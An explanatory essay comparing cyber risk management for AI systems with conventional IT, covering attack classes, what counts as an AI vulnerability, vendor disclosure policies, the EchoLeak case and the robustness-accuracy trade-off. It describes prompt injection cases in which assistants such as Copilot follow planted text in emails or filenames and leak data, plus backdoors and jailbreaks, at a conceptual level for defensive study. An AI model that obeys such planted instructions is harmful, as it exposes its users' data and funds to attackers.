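# Trade-offs in managing the cyber risk of AI systems, compared with conventional IT

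## How cyber risk is managed, and what an AI system adds

Cyber risk management means deciding which harms to computer systems and data an organisation will prevent, limit or accept. It developed for conventional information technology: operating systems, databases, web servers and the programs that people write for them. Security staff list what the organisation owns, look for weaknesses, repair or shield them, restrict who may do what, and prepare for attacks that get through. Organisations now manage AI systems in the same way, although these systems contain a part that nobody wrote line by line.

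The part an AI system adds is the model, a set of numerical weights, often billions of them, that a training process adjusts until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. The finished weights determine how the model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses "model" for these trained weights and "AI system" for the whole product, including the ordinary software, rules, sensors and hardware around them. The distinction matters because an organisation can often change the rest of the system when it cannot change the model.

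As an example, a hypothetical shop handles refunds in two ways. Customers can fill in a web form, and a short program checks the order number, date and amount, then pays if all three pass. Or they can email an assistant built on a large language model (a model that takes in text and produces text). The assistant reads the email, looks up the order in the shop's database and issues the refund through a payment tool. It is called an agent because the model chooses and carries out these actions over several steps. Both systems pay refunds from the same funds and take input from strangers.

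### The vocabulary of cyber risk

An asset is anything the organisation wants to protect, which here means the shop's money and its customers' names, addresses and orders. A threat is someone or something that could harm an asset, such as a fraudster who wants refunds for goods he never bought. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let a threat cause that harm. For example, the shop's form might check that an order number exists but not that the order belongs to the person typing, so anyone who guesses a number can claim the money. Musser and colleagues take their formal definition from a guide by CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause can be a bug, a design decision, a setting, or an unexpected interaction between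 two systems.

Impact is the damage that a successful attack would do, and likelihood is the chance of such an attack within some period. Threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood are the key risk factors in the guide to risk assessment from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency's 2010 definition, which InterPARES Trust's *NIST Risk Management Framework 2010* reproduces, makes risk typically a function of impact and likelihood and leaves open which function. The simplest candidate is the product:

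expected loss = likelihood × impact

Suppose the shop puts the chance that someone exploits its form this year at 10 per cent, and the damage at £40,000. The expected loss is £4,000. A £1,500 repair that cuts the chance to 1 per cent reduces the expected loss by £3,600, so it pays for itself within the year. The formula has well-known limits. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £4 million has the same expected loss of £4,000, but losing £4 million would close the shop. The result is also only as good as the estimate of likelihood, which is partly a guess even for ordinary software.

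Once an organisation knows of a risk, it can accept, mitigate, transfer or avoid it, according to *CC Enterprise Patch Management*, a Missouri Office of Administration compliance document on software flaws. The shop could avoid the risk by taking the form down, transfer part of it by buying insurance against fraud, or accept it by leaving the form alone and budgeting for the losses. Mitigation, in Missouri's usage, covers both eliminating the flaw and putting extra controls around it.

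Musser and colleagues distinguish remediation from mitigation, and this narrower usage is more helpful for AI systems. Remediation removes the underlying vulnerability, for example when a programmer adds the missing check that the order belongs to the customer. Mitigation reduces the likelihood or impact of an attack while the vulnerability remains. If a clerk has to approve every refund above £100, the form is still flawed, but each fraudulent claim now earns little. Residual risk is the risk left after all the chosen measures are in place. In the example, the repair leaves a 1 per cent annual chance of losing £40,000, an expected loss of £400 a year, and somebody in the shop has to decide that this is tolerable.

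### From discovery to patch

Flaws in widely used software are handled in a settled order. If the shop bought its form from a company that sells the same form to thousands of shops, a researcher who notices the missing check tells the company privately, so that it can prepare a fix before fraudsters hear of the problem. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The flaw then receives an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which aims to give every publicly disclosed vulnerability a unique one. Analysts rate the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on properties such as whether the attacker needs an account and what the attacker gains. The company publishes a patch. Each shop tests and installs it, and can then confirm from the version number that the flaw is gone.

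A severity score describes a flaw in general, so it doesn't measure the risk to a particular shop. The likelihood and the damage depend on where that shop has put the form and how much money could be reached through it.

The cycle works as well as it does because a second person can usually reproduce a flaw in ordinary software, and the flaw belongs to a product with a version number. The maker can remove the flaw without changing the product's purpose, and once a customer has installed the patch, the flaw normally stays fixed.

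Even so, patching conventional software has always had drawbacks. In introducing its guide to patch management, NIST describes how business and security leaders often disagree about how much patching is worth and how soon it should happen. A patch can take a system offline for an evening or break another program that relied on the old behaviour. Comparisons with AI that assume conventional software can be repaired instantly and without drawbacks make conventional software look better than it is.

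### The parts an AI system adds

Like the form, the email assistant has a server, a database connection, a payment interface and a good deal of ordinary code, and the old attacks on those parts still work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, leaves those attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies and concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It distinguishes predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs as a fraud detector does, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A sensible shop would put a classifier in front of its language model, so the assistant contains both kinds.

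| Component | In the refund assistant | Attack classes that target it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text on which the supplier trained the model, and old email threads that the shop added | Data poisoning: an attacker inserts or alters training samples so that the trained model misbehaves, in some cases only when a chosen trigger phrase appears (a backdoor). Training data extraction: an attacker queries the model until it reproduces private text from its training. |
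| Weights | The numbers that fix the model's behaviour | Model poisoning: someone with control of the weights plants the misbehaviour there directly. Model extraction: an attacker infers the model's parameters or architecture from its answers. |
| Prompts | The shop's standing instructions and the customer's request | Direct prompting: a user words a request so as to override the developer's restrictions, and a jailbreak is the variety that produces output the developer trained the model to refuse. Prompt extraction: a user gets the model to reveal its standing instructions. |
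| Retrieved documents | Attachments, order notes and policy pages that the system fetches for each case | Indirect prompt injection: a third party plants text in a document, and the model treats it as an instruction. |
| Tools | Order lookup and the payment function | Agent hijacking: an attacker uses planted instructions to make the agent call its tools for the attacker's purposes. |
| Guardrail filters | A separate classifier that blocks suspect emails or replies | Evasion: an attacker alters an input until the classifier gets it wrong; the altered input is an adversarial example. |

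The rows overlap. A customer who emails the shop is the assistant's user, but also an outsider whose text the assistant processes, so the same message could count as a direct or an indirect attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems, such as these filters, are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. If they do, the second layer gives less protection than its owner thinks.

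Most of these attacks fall into categories that security staff have used for decades, based on what the attacker wants. The attacker may want to deny the service to others, for instance with inputs that take excessive computing time, to corrupt the model's output, or to obtain information, which can be as slight as whether one person's record was in the training set (membership inference). For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's limits on what the system will produce, perhaps to harm a third party. Conventional IT has a similar problem with copy protection, where the paying customer is also the adversary.

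Learned components are less new to security than the table may suggest. Musser and colleagues point out that spammers have been working around mail filters for decades. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam classifiers. A spam filter is probably the nearest conventional relative of the model in the refund assistant. People who run spam filters accept that some spam will get through, because a mistake only puts a message in the wrong folder, whereas the assistant's mistakes pay out money.

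All of the attacks in the table involve an adversary, so they are matters of security, which is protection against deliberate attack. Safety is broader and concerns harm from the system whatever the cause, including honest error. If a fraudster plants an instruction in an attachment and collects £90, the shop has a security failure. If the assistant misreads an order number and sends £90 to the wrong customer, there was no attack, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures, including plain inaccuracy, out of their catalogue. Many controls serve both security and safety. The clerk who approves large refunds limits both losses, and Vassilev and colleagues expect resistance to attack to be one part of safety. Security and safety differ more in how their risks are estimated. The shop can measure how often honest misreadings happen and expect that rate to persist, but a fraudster who finds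 one message that works will send it again.

### Where AI flaws depart from software flaws

In July 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center brought together security staff, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials to compare vulnerabilities in AI with those in traditional software. In their write-up, Musser and colleagues named four differences, though the participants did not think them large enough to justify separate processes for AI. Musser and colleagues use "traditional" to mean operating systems, workstation and server programs and mobile apps, and leave open whether hardware or industrial control systems would differ from AI in the same ways.

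The flaw in the web form is in its code, so a programmer can find where the check should be and see why the fraud worked. A model's flaws generally arise from the interaction of training data and training algorithm. Developers often cannot predict them before the model is fully trained, and they cannot easily test the full range of inputs afterwards. Ordinary programs are also hard to test completely, since nobody tests a browser on every possible web page. But a programmer can usually trace a failing input to a cause that a person can read and correct, which is mostly not possible with a model.

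The next difference is in repair, and it has the largest consequences for management. Patching a model may mean retraining it, which is expensive and can make the model worse at handling legitimate requests. For some flaws, patching may not be feasible at all. Musser and colleagues therefore expect developers to be more willing to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online, and to rely more on mitigation and less on remediation. If a shop learns that an email can persuade its AI assistant to give refunds, no corrected line of code will fix the problem, but the shop can cap refunds, add a filter, send unusual cases to a clerk, or switch the assistant off. Being hard to patch may be normal for models, whereas it is an exception in an office network. Conventional IT does include such systems, for example factory controllers that cannot stop for an update and devices whose maker has gone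 out of business, and their operators rely on isolation and monitoring.

Musser and colleagues also describe AI vulnerabilities as often short-lived or local. Some organisations retrain continuously on new data, and others run many copies of one model, each fine-tuned (trained a little further) on local data. An attack that works on one version may then fail on another, and so may a defence. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite later evidence that attacks can carry over, including attack strings that transfer from openly published models to closed ones, and backdoors that survive fine-tuning by later users or additional safety training. The shop therefore cannot assume that a new version of the model stops an old attack, or that a filter tuned to the old version still works. For the web form, the patch notes would normally list the affected versions.

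It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make them harder for a facial recognition system to identify. The person may be trying to evade the system or may just be wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. The shop's assistant will raise similar doubts. If a customer writes a moving account of a ruined birthday and gets a refund two days after the deadline, the customer may have manipulated the assistant, or the assistant may have used the kind of discretion the shop hoped for when it bought it. The form avoids this ambiguity because it only applies the deadline. Musser and colleagues concede that the problem is not necessarily unique to AI, but it is worse where the owner has never written down what the system should refuse.

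The list is somewhat dated, since the workshop met four months before the release of ChatGPT. Musser and colleagues mainly describe poisoned datasets, leaked training data, and attacks on image and voice recognition. Most of these attacks had happened only in research settings, though there was some evidence of real attackers. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues reported that researchers and others had demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions, and that their sophistication and impact were growing steadily. Their catalogue also covers agents separately, which the earlier list does not mention.

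NIST returned to the comparison in December 2025 with a preliminary draft, and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write that the behaviour and vulnerabilities of AI tend to be "more contextual, dynamic, opaque, and harder to predict" than those of other computer systems. The vulnerabilities are also harder to identify, verify, diagnose and document, and some are inherent in the model, its training data or the underlying infrastructure. This is a judgement based on a literature review, expert advice and public working sessions. It is much more convincing for learned models than for some of the other systems it covers. Megas and colleagues decline to define AI and include expert systems and heuristic search among their examples, although a program that follows rules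 written by people need not be opaque.

It adds to the 2023 list the difficulty of verifying and documenting a flaw, which arises at the start of the patch cycle, before anyone has tried a repair. A researcher who reports the web form's missing check can give the steps in three lines, and the company will see the same result on its own machine. A report about the assistant would have to state which model was running, what its standing instructions were, which documents the system had fetched, and how many times the researcher sent the email before the attack worked, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

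## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and who should be told

Even a complete report of this kind achieves little if the company that receives it does not consider the problem a vulnerability. Under the CERT definition, whether a problem is a vulnerability depends on a security policy, which is a rule about who may see, change or use something. CERT/CC, the coordination centre that publishes this definition, also lists one from NIST, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger.

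### Testing the definition on hard cases

Wearing sunglasses in front of a face recogniser breaks a policy only if there is one. A shop that uses a camera to count returning customers probably has no rule that everyone must be recognisable. A border agency that requires travellers to bare their faces does, so a traveller who wears sunglasses there is evading a control. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face has a policy of keeping everyone else out. Sunglasses that stop the phone from recognising its owner are a nuisance, but a patterned pair that made it accept a stranger would break the policy, whatever the stranger's motive. The definition can therefore be applied clearly only once the owner has said what the recogniser is for.

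An attacker creates a pixel-level adversarial example by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Whether this breaks a policy depends on what the label controls and whether an attacker could reach the pixels. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers who added noise to X-rays until a model classified abnormal scans as normal. This violates the hospital's policy if an outsider can alter a scan before it reaches the model. Otherwise, the model still has the flaw, but an attacker can't use it to affect a patient. Musser and colleagues complain that much research assumes that attackers have this access. A similar attack on antivirus software is a clearer violation. Researchers appended harmless code from a gaming repository to ransomware, and the Cylance antivirus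 engine then classified the ransomware as benign. Anyone who writes malware can do this, and the product's purpose is to keep malware out.

A jailbreak that yields freely available information, such as a passage from a chemistry textbook, meets the definition of a vulnerability because it breaks an explicit policy of the developer, who trained the model to refuse. Its impact is close to zero, since the user could have found the same information in a library. Those who want such reports taken seriously can argue that the jailbreak still reveals a weakness in the model's safeguards, and that the same wording might later produce information that isn't freely available. Finding out whether it would requires testing, because the definition doesn't settle that question.

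A leaked system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model) is harder to classify, because the two sides may disagree about what the policy is. TecnetOne, a security company, says that the engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft Copilot, including prompt injections that exposed its system prompt. Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the website HackingPassion. The CERT definition includes implicit policies, and a developer who instructs a model never to reveal its prompt seems to have one, although Microsoft was entitled to decide that its prompt was not a secret. If the prompt contained the password to a payment account, the leak would plainly be a breach, although putting the password there would be the worse mistake.

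The last case is a wrong answer with no attacker. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that refunds are open for 60 days when the limit is 30. The shop may lose money, but nobody has gained access to anything, so neither definition covers it. If the assistant instead reveals another customer's home address while answering an honest question, it has violated a security policy, and the CERT definition covers that behaviour even though there was no attacker. A vendor that rejects a report only because the person who triggered the problem meant no harm is applying a narrower rule than CERT's.

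### How wide to draw the scope

The definition leaves the system's owner to set the policy, and both a broad policy and a narrow one can cause problems. If the shop promises to treat every unintended reply as a vulnerability, it will receive reports of rude poems and wrong dates that its staff cannot fix because they do not control the model, and a report of refund fraud will wait in the same queue. If the shop accepts only faults in its own code, nobody may take responsibility for the refund fraud, because the shop will blame the model and the model's developer will blame the way the shop connected it to a payment tool.

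Security teams already struggle with the volume of ordinary reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted an average of 174 new CVEs a day in the first part of 2026, up from 132 in 2025, and forecast 70,135 for the year. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that Cerkovnik of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has told security leaders to prepare to convince their superiors that never patching a flaw "is an option". Leaving some known flaws in place is therefore becoming accepted practice in conventional IT too, though because teams lack time rather than because no repair is possible.

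Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined what AI vendors count as a vulnerability. They drew 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then searched company websites and bug bounty platforms for each company's rules on reporting flaws. About 40 per cent of the vendors run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. They found no reporting channel for another 96 vendors (36 per cent), although a published disclosure policy is the first step in the joint guide by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) and other agencies.

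Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant parts of their policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of the researchers separately coded 100 passages, and their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The table shows how many times the policies placed some of the main types of flaw in or out of scope.

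| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept a flaw when their policy describes it by a familiar result, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, but are much less willing to when the policy describes it by what the model does. The counts are small, and vendors do not always act as their written policies suggest. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code, although its policy does not mention AI flaws.

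The vendors' reasons for exclusion vary in quality. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said that the behaviour was expected, both of which fit the CERT definition reasonably well. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Five vendors cited findings that others could not reproduce. Two said that patching was impossible, and OpenAI argued that model security issues do not suit bug bounties because they are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. That may be a good reason not to pay a bounty, but it doesn't determine whether someone can violate a policy, and a customer who has connected the model to a payment account would still want to know about the problem.

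Vendors that do accept reports of AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for ordinary flaws. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found that 20 paid on the same scale as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public incident reports that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5 per cent of the vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident database draws heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of content problems compared with quiet security failures. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated safety channels. They do not ask vendors to reclassify these problems as vulnerabilities, and point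 out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting abusive text. Eight vendors already have a separate address for AI reports, but offer no reward for them.

### What CVE identifiers and CVSS scores assume

Once a vendor accepts a report, it may ask for a CVE identifier and a CVSS score. Both rely on a version number, a reproducible effect and a fix, the same conditions that make the patch cycle work for ordinary software.

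Version labels can make vulnerabilities hard to detect even in the ordinary software around a model. A vulnerability scanner usually checks whether the installed version falls within an affected range, such as 2.1 to 2.4. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of AI software that breaks this check. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, label builds with numbers such as b7824, and other projects use development tags or a "latest" label that moves to each new release. A scanner that expects standard version numbers either stops with an error or gives a wrong result without warning. Yang and colleagues deal with this labelling problem by converting the labels to a comparable form.

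Reproducibility is harder to restore, because an attack on an AI system may work only some of the time. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a coding assistant that followed instructions hidden in a file's name. Tenable listed the operating system, the editor, the assistant's version and the underlying model (Claude Sonnet 4), but still warned that the method did not succeed on every attempt. A vendor that tried it twice without success could close the report in good faith. For flaws in a model itself, Yang and colleagues treat the finding as statistical, based on how often the model misbehaves and under which changes to the input. CVSS has no field for that frequency. Its nearest field, attack complexity, can only be low or high, so an attack that works once in 50 attempts can receive the same score as one that works nearly every time.

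People in the CVE programme have mostly responded by assigning identifiers to applications. NVIDIA argues that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load it. The programme's AI working group makes much the same point in a draft playbook, according to CVE Board minutes. Zafran, a security vendor, reports that the group's early position was to distinguish prompt injections by their result, so one that exposes personal data could receive an identifier, but one that only gets past a detection filter generally would not.

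This gives each CVE an owner who can act on it, but a flaw in a shared model gets no CVE of its own. If a hundred applications use a model that obeys planted instructions, each application may receive a separate CVE after someone attacks it. By contrast, a flaw in a widely used software library gets one identifier, which everyone who depends on the library can look up. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw, partly fills the gap. MITRE (2024) added an entry for prompt injection, and Cisco describes one for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. CERT had earlier gone further and issued a vulnerability note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights. Such entries warn developers about a type of flaw, but a shop cannot use them to find out whether its own assistant has it.

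### EchoLeak, an AI flaw that fitted the process

The ordinary process can work for an AI system, as it did for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that reads a user's email and files. An outside attacker could use a single email to make it send them internal data, without the user clicking on anything. Every company that used Copilot had a policy, written or unwritten, against sending internal data to attackers.

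Reddy and Gujral (2025) give the timeline in *EchoLeak*. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft introduced a first fix in April, but according to The Decoder, new problems surfaced in May, and Aim delayed publication until Microsoft had fixed those too. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. The advisory and Aim's account appeared on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, so "real-world" in the paper's title refers to a product in real use, not to a known theft.

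The CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025) has a dash in place of the affected version and a tag marking Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. The missing version has little to do with AI, since any software that runs only on the vendor's servers raises the same difficulty. Without a version to check, customers have to take Microsoft's word that the flaw is gone. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data, but the database's analysts accepted neither point. Analysts also disagree in this way about ordinary software.

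EchoLeak fitted the CVE process because Microsoft controlled the whole system and could change the ordinary code around the model. Reddy and Gujral mention, for example, a change that strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. The model still tended to follow planted text. Aim's researchers told Fortune (2025) that EchoLeak came from a fundamental design flaw in agents built on language models, and compared it with the software vulnerabilities of the 1990s. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft later patched another Copilot data leak, CVE-2026-24301, again on its servers. The technique behind it may affect other AI models, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. The CVE process closed these particular routes of attack, much as it has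 long closed individual memory errors in conventional programs without ending memory errors in general. Such fixes are still worth having, provided that nobody takes a closed CVE to mean that Copilot is safe from prompt injection.

### Disclosure when no patch will come

In coordinated disclosure, the reporter proposes a publication date and negotiates it with the vendor, sometimes through a third party, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains. CERT/CC advises against the older name, "responsible disclosure", because both sides used it against each other. Vendors called it irresponsible to publish before a patch existed, and finders called it irresponsible not to fix the flaw sooner. While publication is delayed, an attacker may find the same flaw, and the people who run the system don't know about it. The usual justification for waiting is that a patch will arrive before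 an attacker finds the flaw. EchoLeak was repaired during the five months it was kept private.

Suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets refunds out of the shop's assistant, and the maker replies that it cannot train the weakness out of the model. A researcher who waited for a patch would wait indefinitely. A delay can still be useful if the maker uses it to build a filter or tell its customers to cap refunds, and the researcher can set the publication date to allow for that work. Once the work is finished, further silence mainly benefits the maker and harms shops that are still deciding whether to buy. The best argument for holding something back is that the exact wording would help fraudsters who could not have found it themselves. Publishing the weakness and its conditions without the wording partly addresses that concern. Similarly, many participants in the 2022 workshop wanted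 developers to disclose important trade-offs between security and performance, but many also opposed telling the public about every vulnerability, according to Musser and colleagues.

When an attack works on several vendors' models, the researcher must decide whom to tell. Telling only one vendor leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely and means the slowest can hold up publication. Conventional IT has the same difficulty with flaws in shared protocols, and coordinators such as CERT/CC exist partly to manage it. In those cases, though, each vendor normally has a repair to prepare, and the reporter can usually find out who uses the protocol. A researcher who tests the shop's assistant may be unable to find out which company's model it runs on. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI applications either forward reports to the model provider or name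 the AI services they depend on. Even when the right companies are told, they may not fix the problem. Piao and colleagues recall that an earlier team told several providers of language systems about an attack using invisible characters and received little response, and most had not implemented a fix at the time.

Some researchers would prefer a separate process. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed one for algorithmic flaws in general in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, because reporting of AI harms was ad hoc and the security process did not suit them. By 2025 others were calling for standard report forms, legal protection for testers and relays to pass reports along the supply chain, covering bias and misuse as well as attacks. Participants in the 2022 workshop saw less need for this, at least for security flaws, because they expected CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure to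 be broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. A separate process would give people a way to report hallucinations and harmful output. But reporters would have to choose a channel early, when they may not yet know whether an odd reply is harmless or the first step towards a data leak. A single point of entry, with the vendor sorting reports, would avoid this but lengthen the queue.

In 2026 CISA called for AI companies to be more closely integrated into the existing CVE programme, which could let them become official reporters of vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Large software companies already have a comparable role, and Microsoft itself assigned the identifier for EchoLeak. This arrangement is quick and leaves the decision to people who know the product, but it also lets a company judge reports against it. Whether a finding such as Russell's counts as a vulnerability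 therefore depends heavily on how the company interprets its own policy.

### The legal position of outside researchers

Anyone who tests a system without its owner's permission may also be breaking the law. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also forbids knowingly sending code or commands and thereby intentionally damaging a computer. Siva Kumar and colleagues applied both prohibitions to a paying customer who sends queries to an image recognition service. They thought that evasion, in which the customer's input makes the service give a wrong answer, was unlikely to violate either, because the customer bypasses no barrier and impairs no data. They considered copying a model by recording its answers riskier, because some appeals courts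 had held that a user who broke the terms of service exceeded authorised access, and such terms often forbid reverse engineering.

Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Court did so in 2021, removing much of the legal risk of merely using permitted access for an unwelcome purpose, but it left open whether a limit on access must be technical or can also come from a contract. Musser and colleagues say that the prohibition on damage may cover some attacks that involve no unauthorised access, since "damage" includes any impairment of a system's integrity. They advised against a new law on hacking AI because it could easily cover harmless conduct.

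Researchers therefore rely largely on permission. A vendor's disclosure policy can include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18 per cent of those that don't. Some countries protect researchers by law. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a French provision for people who report in good faith and only to the national cybersecurity agency, and a Lithuanian law that defines legitimate disclosure and restricts how testers may affect the system. These protections are for people who report vulnerabilities, so what counts as a vulnerability matters to researchers as well as vendors. If a company's policy excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who reports one may lose both the safe harbour and the reward.

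## Repairing, filtering or withdrawing a flawed model

Once a company accepts that a report describes a real vulnerability in, say, its refund assistant, it can retrain the model, try to remove part of what the model learned, put a filter around it, or take it out of service. Each option has drawbacks, and some of them usually affect honest customers.

### Why repairing a model can make it worse

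The usual argument that a flawed model is hard to repair rests on how it stores what it has learned. No single weight contains a rule, such as "pay people who tell sad stories", that an engineer could delete. Each weight contributes a little to many different answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It describes a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers that each layer computes as the model writes. The detector missed fewer jailbreaks when it read every layer than when it read only some. This suggests that signs of harmful content are spread across layers, but the cause of a behaviour could still be more concentrated.

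If many behaviours share the same weights, a change that suppresses one will probably alter others. An assistant trained to distrust customers' stories about ruined birthdays may start refusing customers whose stories are true. The change can also undo an earlier repair. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) cites research in which further fine-tuning disrupted a model's safety training. These side effects vary widely in size and are close to zero for some tasks.

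The shop can't list every email that triggers the flaw, so it can't just block those emails and leave the model's weights unchanged. A fraudster can reword a message, translate it, spread it over three emails or move it into an attachment. Training on a thousand known attacks therefore helps only as far as the model generalises from them, and the model may also wrongly treat similar honest emails as attacks.

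Together these points make a loss of performance likely, though not certain. They apply only to the model, and the shop can cap refunds without changing the model's weights. Whether some loss is unavoidable is partly a mathematical question, which researchers have studied most closely for adversarial examples.

### The robustness-accuracy trade-off

A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within a set limit. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple task in which no classifier can score very highly on both.

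In their task, a classifier has to work out from a set of clues whether each input's label is +1 or −1. One clue, also +1 or −1, is fairly reliable and matches the label with probability p, say 95 per cent. Each of the other clues is weak, a random number whose average leans slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each leaning by 0.03 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. A single weak clue points to the right label only about 51 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 still leans by 0.03, but its spread is only 0.01, so it points to the right label more than 99 per cent of the time. A classifier trained purely for standard accuracy will therefore depend on the weak clues.

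Now let an attacker shift every clue by up to 0.06. This barely affects the reliable clue, but it moves each weak clue from leaning 0.03 the right way to leaning 0.03 the wrong way. The change is tiny compared with the natural spread of any one clue, yet the average now points to the wrong label more than 99 per cent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier makes errors on at most a share d of ordinary inputs, then under this attack

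robust accuracy ≤ d × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and d = 1 per cent, the limit is 19 per cent. The reliable clue is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1 per cent of all inputs can fail on at most a fifth of these, so on at least four-fifths of them it must follow the weak clues against the reliable one. The attacker takes the other 95 per cent of inputs, where the reliable clue is right, and reverses their weak clues. These inputs now look exactly like ordinary inputs of the opposite label on which the reliable clue is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak clues at least four-fifths of the time, but now this makes it wrong. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the 95 per cent, which is 19 per cent of all inputs.

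A classifier that uses only the reliable clue scores 95 per cent with or without the attack. Protection therefore lowers standard accuracy by about four percentage points in this task, and collecting more data would not reduce the loss. For a classifier that screens refund emails, the reliable clue might be whether the order belongs to the sender, and the weak clues might be thousands of small features of wording that a fraudster can imitate.

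The proof assumes that an attacker can make an input of one label indistinguishable from an input of the other, which may not be true of real data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on four collections of images, including CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from different categories were 0.212 apart, whereas the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. Apart from a handful of duplicated or unclear pictures, the gap in all four collections was at least three times the size of the attack. If categories are more than twice as far apart as an attack can reach, a rule that assigns each picture to the nearest category always withstands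 the attack. The paper concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and comes from current training methods.

Their proof shows that a perfect classifier exists for such data, but it doesn't provide a way to train one, because the rule requires knowing where every possible picture of each category lies. The networks they trained still showed a trade-off on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent standard accuracy and zero under attack, while adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked inputs, gave 83.5 and 43.5 per cent. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised one network's accuracy under attack from 59.8 to 97.2 per cent without lowering its standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, arguing that even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, current models may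 get their accuracy from fragile clues that robust training takes away. The two positions are compatible, since the proof concerns what is possible and Tsipras and colleagues were describing what training tends to produce, which is what a company that has to fix a model this year depends on.

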